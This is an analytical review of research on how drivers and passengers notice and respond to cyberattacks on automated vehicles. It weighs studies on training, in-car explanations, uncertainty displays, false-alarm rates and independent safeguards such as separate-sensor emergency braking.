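Many simulator studies of "cyberattacks" do not attack the car's perception. In a study by Zhang, Petit and Roberts (2019), summarised by Aliebrahimi, ten people rode in a simulated car in autonomous mode. The researchers sounded a horn on an empty road, lit the check-engine warning and took away control of the vehicle. Half of the participants pulled over for the engine warning. Participants knew little about attacks on vehicles and thought them unlikely, and even those who were aware of what was happening could misjudge it.

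Misjudging the cause of an engine warning is fairly harmless, since pulling over is sensible whether the cause is a hacker or an oil leak. But when the attack is an altered sign or road patch, a driver who misjudges the cause may do nothing.

Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, simulated a robotaxi at Level 4 to 5. Each of the 50 participants took three rides through a virtual Coventry in the front passenger seat. One ride was normal. In another, the car changed its route without telling them, and in the third, a ransom demand took over the tablet they used to manage the trip.

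| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Normal ride | Route change | Ransom demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Trust | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Perceived risk | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| Intention to use the service | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

Trust fell by about the same amount after either attack, with no statistically significant difference. The paper gives two test statistics for trust, 31.74 in the text and 60.53 in a table, but either would make the overall effect highly significant. The route change, unlike a misread speed limit, was visible to passengers through the window, though it was silent.

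These passengers had no controls to take over, and all the results come from questionnaires. Counting how many people reached for the tablet's SOS button would have given at least one measure of behaviour.

### Knowledge and training

An obvious remedy for drivers who see an attack and carry on is to teach them about attacks. Aliebrahimi reports that participants who knew more about cybersecurity had better situation awareness, and she calls it crucial to raise drivers' awareness of cybersecurity.

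Her evidence for this is weak. She scored situation awareness from 0 to 4 using four questions about the drive, such as the colour of the vehicle behind, and only one question concerned the attack. She made 28 comparisons between these scores and survey responses, using seven survey measures in each of the four drives. Seven comparisons were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. One of the seven appears to be an error, because the published test statistic (F = 1.2) corresponds to a p-value of about .36, not the reported .01.

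In the stop-sign drive, familiarity with hacking terms had no significant link to situation awareness. The two measures with a significant link were believing that encryption is important and feeling protected against identity theft, and neither would obviously help someone notice stickers on a sign. Attentive people may both score well on memory questions and pick up technical terms. The analysis doesn't relate knowledge to whether drivers stopped, which is what matters for safety.

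Situation awareness probably matters when drivers have to take over. In a simulator study by Clark and colleagues (2017) that Aliebrahimi cites, drivers who took over successfully when the automation failed had higher situation awareness than those who did not, and drivers with higher awareness reacted faster.

Petkac ran an experiment at Old Dominion University that randomly assigned people to training, which gives much better evidence than a correlation. One group received a programme called the 3M training method and the other a placebo programme, so that sitting through a lesson could not alone explain a difference. Both groups then faced three kinds of attack in the simulator, which Petkac labels behavioural, informational and system hacking, and which cover much more than altered signs. The drivers who received the 3M training looked more often at information relevant to the attack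 and controlled the vehicle more steadily than the placebo group.

Petkac's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and it describes the setting only as automated driving. At Level 3, teaching drivers where to look can help only when they glance up at the road.

The content of a lesson may matter more than how much it teaches drivers about cybersecurity. In Aliebrahimi's simulator, the common failure was to notice something odd and do nothing. A lesson for Level 3 drivers might therefore focus on a simple habit, such as checking on every glance at the road that the car's speed and position fit what they see, and taking over if not. This habit would work against attacks nobody has thought of yet, and also against ordinary failures, which are far more common. In the commuting study by Nkusi and colleagues, drivers who had met the system's announced limits reacted sooner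 to a silent failure, which is consistent with this approach.

### What an explanation can correct

Unlike training, an explanation can reach the driver at the moment of failure. But researchers have often designed explanations to raise trust, which is the wrong aim for a car under attack. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) tested explanations based on the three levels of situation awareness and counted higher trust and acceptance as a success. It found partial support for the prediction that these explanations increase situational trust. If the car has just misread a sign, though, a driver reassured by a fluent explanation is worse off than one who got no explanation.

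A more useful explanation makes the driver's understanding of the car more accurate, even when it makes the car look worse. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) describes an example on real roads, in which researchers connected a system called CW-Net to a self-driving car's planning software. CW-Net showed the driver, as percentages, which concepts were active in the planner, such as being close to another vehicle.

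In one case, the car stopped and the driver blamed a traffic cone, but the explanation suggested that the car was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. In another, the car got stuck near parked vehicles in a pick-up area. The driver thought the area itself was the cause, but the explanation pointed to the parked vehicles. When the driver restarted the automation farther from them, the car moved off, as the explanation had implied it would.

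Of these cases, the non-existent vehicle is the most like an attack, because the car's perception was wrong and it had issued no fault message. The explanation helped because it showed what the software was acting on, which the driver could compare with the empty road. But the car was stationary, and the driver had time to think and try again, which a Level 3 driver at 95 km/h does not have.

Li and colleagues at Penn State are testing whether explanations help drivers when a Level 3 system is under adversarial attack. Each driver in their simulator experiences automation of varying reliability, while the type of attack and the presence of an explanation differ between groups. The researchers measure situation awareness and takeover performance. In their preliminary results, the benefit of explanations appears to vary with the type of attack.

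This pattern is plausible. If a road patch makes the car steer left, a message such as "following lane to the left" clearly conflicts with a straight road. If the car misses a sign, there may be no action to explain. But with two attack types and equal groups, showing that explanations help more against one takes about four times as many participants as showing an average benefit of the same size, so the preliminary pattern could easily change.

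### Wrong explanations

The main objection to relying on explanations is that a fooled system will produce a wrong one. In *What did my car say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues measured how people respond to such mistakes. Each of the 232 participants watched nine scenes of a simulated car, 10 to 30 seconds long, three times. The spoken and written explanations differed in accuracy each time. For example, when the car braked for a pedestrian, one explanation was accurate, another gave the wrong reason (a cyclist crossing), and the third got both the reason and the action wrong (merging right instead of braking).

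| Response to the video | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort in relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car, not take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

The car drove correctly in every video, so people who wanted to take control after a wrong explanation had no need to. Confidence fell by a further 0.45 points when the wrongly announced action would have caused a crash. People evidently treat an explanation as a sign of what the car might do next.

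During an attack, the same reaction would be right. Suppose the car reads an altered stop sign as a speed limit and announces "Continuing, speed limit 45". The announcement accurately reports what the network computed, even though the network is wrong about the road. A driver who hears it and looks up has a strong clue that something is wrong. The objection therefore applies much less to explanations that accurately report the network's mistake than to explanations that reassure.

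Kaufman and colleagues never paired a wrong explanation with wrong driving. Their set-up also made errors easy to catch, because participants watched the road throughout and saw each scene three times. In research they cite by Cabitza and colleagues, non-experts tended to miss errors in an AI's explanations and believed the system without checking it. A driver who hears "speed limit 45" while reading might do the same.

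The specificity of an explanation also matters. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared vague explanations, which can conceal all of a car's perception errors, with detailed ones, which can expose them. A passenger can check "van ahead on my lane", but "Slowing because of the road ahead" would be true in almost any situation. The researchers gave the car a 5% perception error rate, which made one of the 22 detailed explanations wrong. Passengers could not take over, but the researchers measured how much they felt like doing so.

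An error rate of one in 22 makes it hard to use wrong explanations as an alarm. A driver who took over after every such mistake would do so about once per ride, nearly always unnecessarily. If explanations are often wrong while the car drives well, drivers will learn to ignore the mistakes, including any that do call for taking over.

### When the network is confidently wrong

During an attack, the source of an in-car display's information matters more than the display's appearance. A display can show what the car has detected, the system's confidence in that detection, or a warning from a source the attack has not affected. The table lists what each type of display would show during three attacks, assuming the network assigns high confidence to its mistake.

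| Display | Stop sign read as a speed limit | Stop sign missed | Road patch bends the lane lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detected objects and lines | A speed limit | No sign | A curve on a straight road |
| Uncertainty | Low | Nothing to be uncertain about | Low |
| Independent warning | "Map shows a stop sign here" | "Map shows a stop sign here" | "Map shows a straight lane" |

Showing drivers what the network detects can help even when the network is wrong, provided that they compare the display with the road. Boxes drawn on the camera image would make a missed stop sign easier to notice than a list of detected signs would, because the driver would see the sign without a box. *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2025) tests this kind of highlighting for remote assistants, who help automated vehicles from a distance. The study also measures complacency,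 a reasonable concern because a screen full of correct boxes may persuade people that they can stop checking. Unlike remote assistants, whose job is to look at the screen, Level 3 drivers are free to look at something else.

An uncertainty display helps when the perception system has low confidence, for example in fog or when snow half covers a sign. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley et al., 2025) studies how such displays affect users' perceptions over time. Under attack, though, the displayed certainty comes from the network that the attacker has manipulated, so the display may show the highest confidence in the detections the driver should trust least. It could then be worse than no display, because a driver who has learned that the car flags uncertain detections will take a missing flag to mean that the detection is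 reliable.

A weaker attack may make the network switch between two labels from one frame to the next, and a display of uncertainty would reveal this. Such a display is a reasonable aid against poorly executed attacks and bad weather, but it cannot be the main defence against a careful attacker, who may be able to make the network confidently wrong.

An independent warning is the only one of the three that can alert a driver who is not already watching the road and questioning what the car detects. It needs a source whose errors differ from the main network's, such as a map, lidar or a second network with different training. Tests on production cars are encouraging because most attacks designed on research networks failed on the cars. An attack aimed at a car's main network might fail on its second network for the same reason, and the car could then detect that the two disagree. An attacker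 who knows both networks can try to fool them together, but that is harder.

The warning also has to include an instruction. A driver who looks up from a phone and sees "Possible cyberattack" won't know whether to brake, steer or restart the system, but can follow "Stop sign ahead, brake now" without knowing what went wrong.

### False alarms

A detector that is almost always right can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a driver passes 100 signs a day, one sign in a million carries a dangerous alteration, and the detector catches every altered sign but also flags one ordinary sign in 10,000. The driver would get three or four false alarms a year and one genuine warning about every 27 years, so only about 1% of the warnings would be real.

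Whether such a warning is worth giving depends on what it asks for. Let $p$ be the probability that a warning is genuine, $B$ the benefit of a genuine warning and $C$ the cost of a false one. Warning the driver is worthwhile on average if

$$p\,B > (1-p)\,C, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

At $p = 1\%$, the benefit of a correct alarm has to be more than 99 times the harm of a false one. A chime that makes the driver look up for two seconds probably meets this threshold, because it does almost no harm and could prevent a serious crash. Sudden hard braking on a busy motorway may not, because each false alarm endangers the people behind. A car could therefore start with a mild prompt and slow down slightly, and take stronger measures only when more of its sources disagree with the main network.

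The formula doesn't account for how false alarms affect later responses. A driver who has looked up for nothing ten times may ignore the next alarm, which would lower $B$. In Chen and Liu's experiment, false alarms damaged trust less than missed obstacles did, but the errors came within minutes of each other, so the result may not apply to alarms that come every few months. An attacker could also use harmless stickers to set off the detector repeatedly, until drivers ignore the warning or ask the dealer to disable it.

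### Safeguards that act without the driver

A car that has detected a disagreement can act without waiting for the driver. Chen and colleagues compared automatic safeguards with driver intervention in OpenPilot, a Level 2 driver-assistance software. Their simulation used a driver model that follows fixed rules instead of human participants.

The model driver brakes hard in response to a collision warning, unexpected acceleration, an unsafe following distance, excessive speed or another car cutting in. It steers back to the centre after a lane departure warning or when the car gets within half a metre of a lane line. In the main tests, it always reacted 2.5 seconds after the trigger.

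The simulated car drove at 50 mph towards slower traffic in six scenarios, including one in which the lead vehicle stopped suddenly. The researchers injected errors of the size reported in earlier studies of adversarial patches. The errors falsified the distance to the car ahead in one set of runs, the steering path in another, and both in a third. Without any safeguard, every attacked run ended in an accident. Of the 120 runs without an attack, 12 ended in an accident, ten of them in the sudden-stop scenario.

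| Share of accidents prevented | Wrong distance | Wrong steering | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model driver alone | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Emergency braking on the corrupted data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking on independent data | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Model driver and command check | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Model driver, command check and independent braking | 100% | 53% | 52% |

The command check is a piece of software that blocks acceleration or braking commands outside a safe range.

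When the attack falsified the distance, emergency braking that used data from its own independent sensor prevented every accident, while the same braking on corrupted data prevented fewer than one in five. The simulated driver, who responded after a 2.5-second delay, prevented far fewer accidents than the independent braking.

No safeguard worked nearly as well against wrong steering. Emergency braking prevented about 40% of these accidents, but only because the car was also accelerating towards a vehicle in front, which triggered the brakes and stopped the car before it left its lane. Every scenario included a vehicle in front. Sato and colleagues designed their road patch for a clear road, where emergency braking would have nothing to react to, so the 40% figure probably does not apply to their attack.

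When the attack combined both errors, the model driver alone surprisingly prevented 69% of accidents, more than against either error separately. This is probably because the false distance made the car accelerate, which prompted the driver to brake, and braking also kept the car from drifting out of its lane.

Adding other safeguards made the car less safe in this test than it was with an alert driver alone. Chen and colleagues attribute this to emergency braking overriding the driver, but that can't be the whole explanation, because prevention had already dropped to 38% with only the command check added, and adding emergency braking raised it to about 50%. The drop suggests the check is responsible, but the check had the lowest priority in the simulation and should not have overridden the driver, so the cause is unclear.

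The researchers also tested a neural network that took over when the controls it computed differed too much from OpenPilot's. Although it received correct sensor data, it prevented only 23% to 40% of accidents. When the attack falsified the distance to the car ahead, the network avoided nearly all collisions with that car but sent the simulated car out of its lane in about two-thirds of the runs.

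Faster reactions helped most against wrong steering. The model driver prevented 78% of those accidents when it reacted after one second and 40% when it reacted after 3.5 seconds. Slippery roads made steering attacks much harder to counter. When the model driver was combined with the command check and emergency braking that relied on corrupted data, the share of accidents prevented fell from 47% to 18% after road grip was reduced by three-quarters, as on ice.

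Real drivers would do worse than the model driver because they do not always respond. If only half of them intervened, as happened at the stop sign in Aliebrahimi's study, the share prevented by the driver alone would fall from 48% to about 24%. The model driver also gets a lane departure warning that a real driver might not. The simulation falsified the steering path directly, whereas a real road patch makes the network misjudge the lane lines, so a warning based on those lines might never sound.

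Drivers contribute even less at Level 3, because someone who is reading will often need more than 3.5 seconds to respond, the most the simulation allowed. Independent emergency braking works equally well whether or not the driver is watching the road. The equivalent protection against a steering attack would be an independent measurement of the lane's position, which this comparison did not include.
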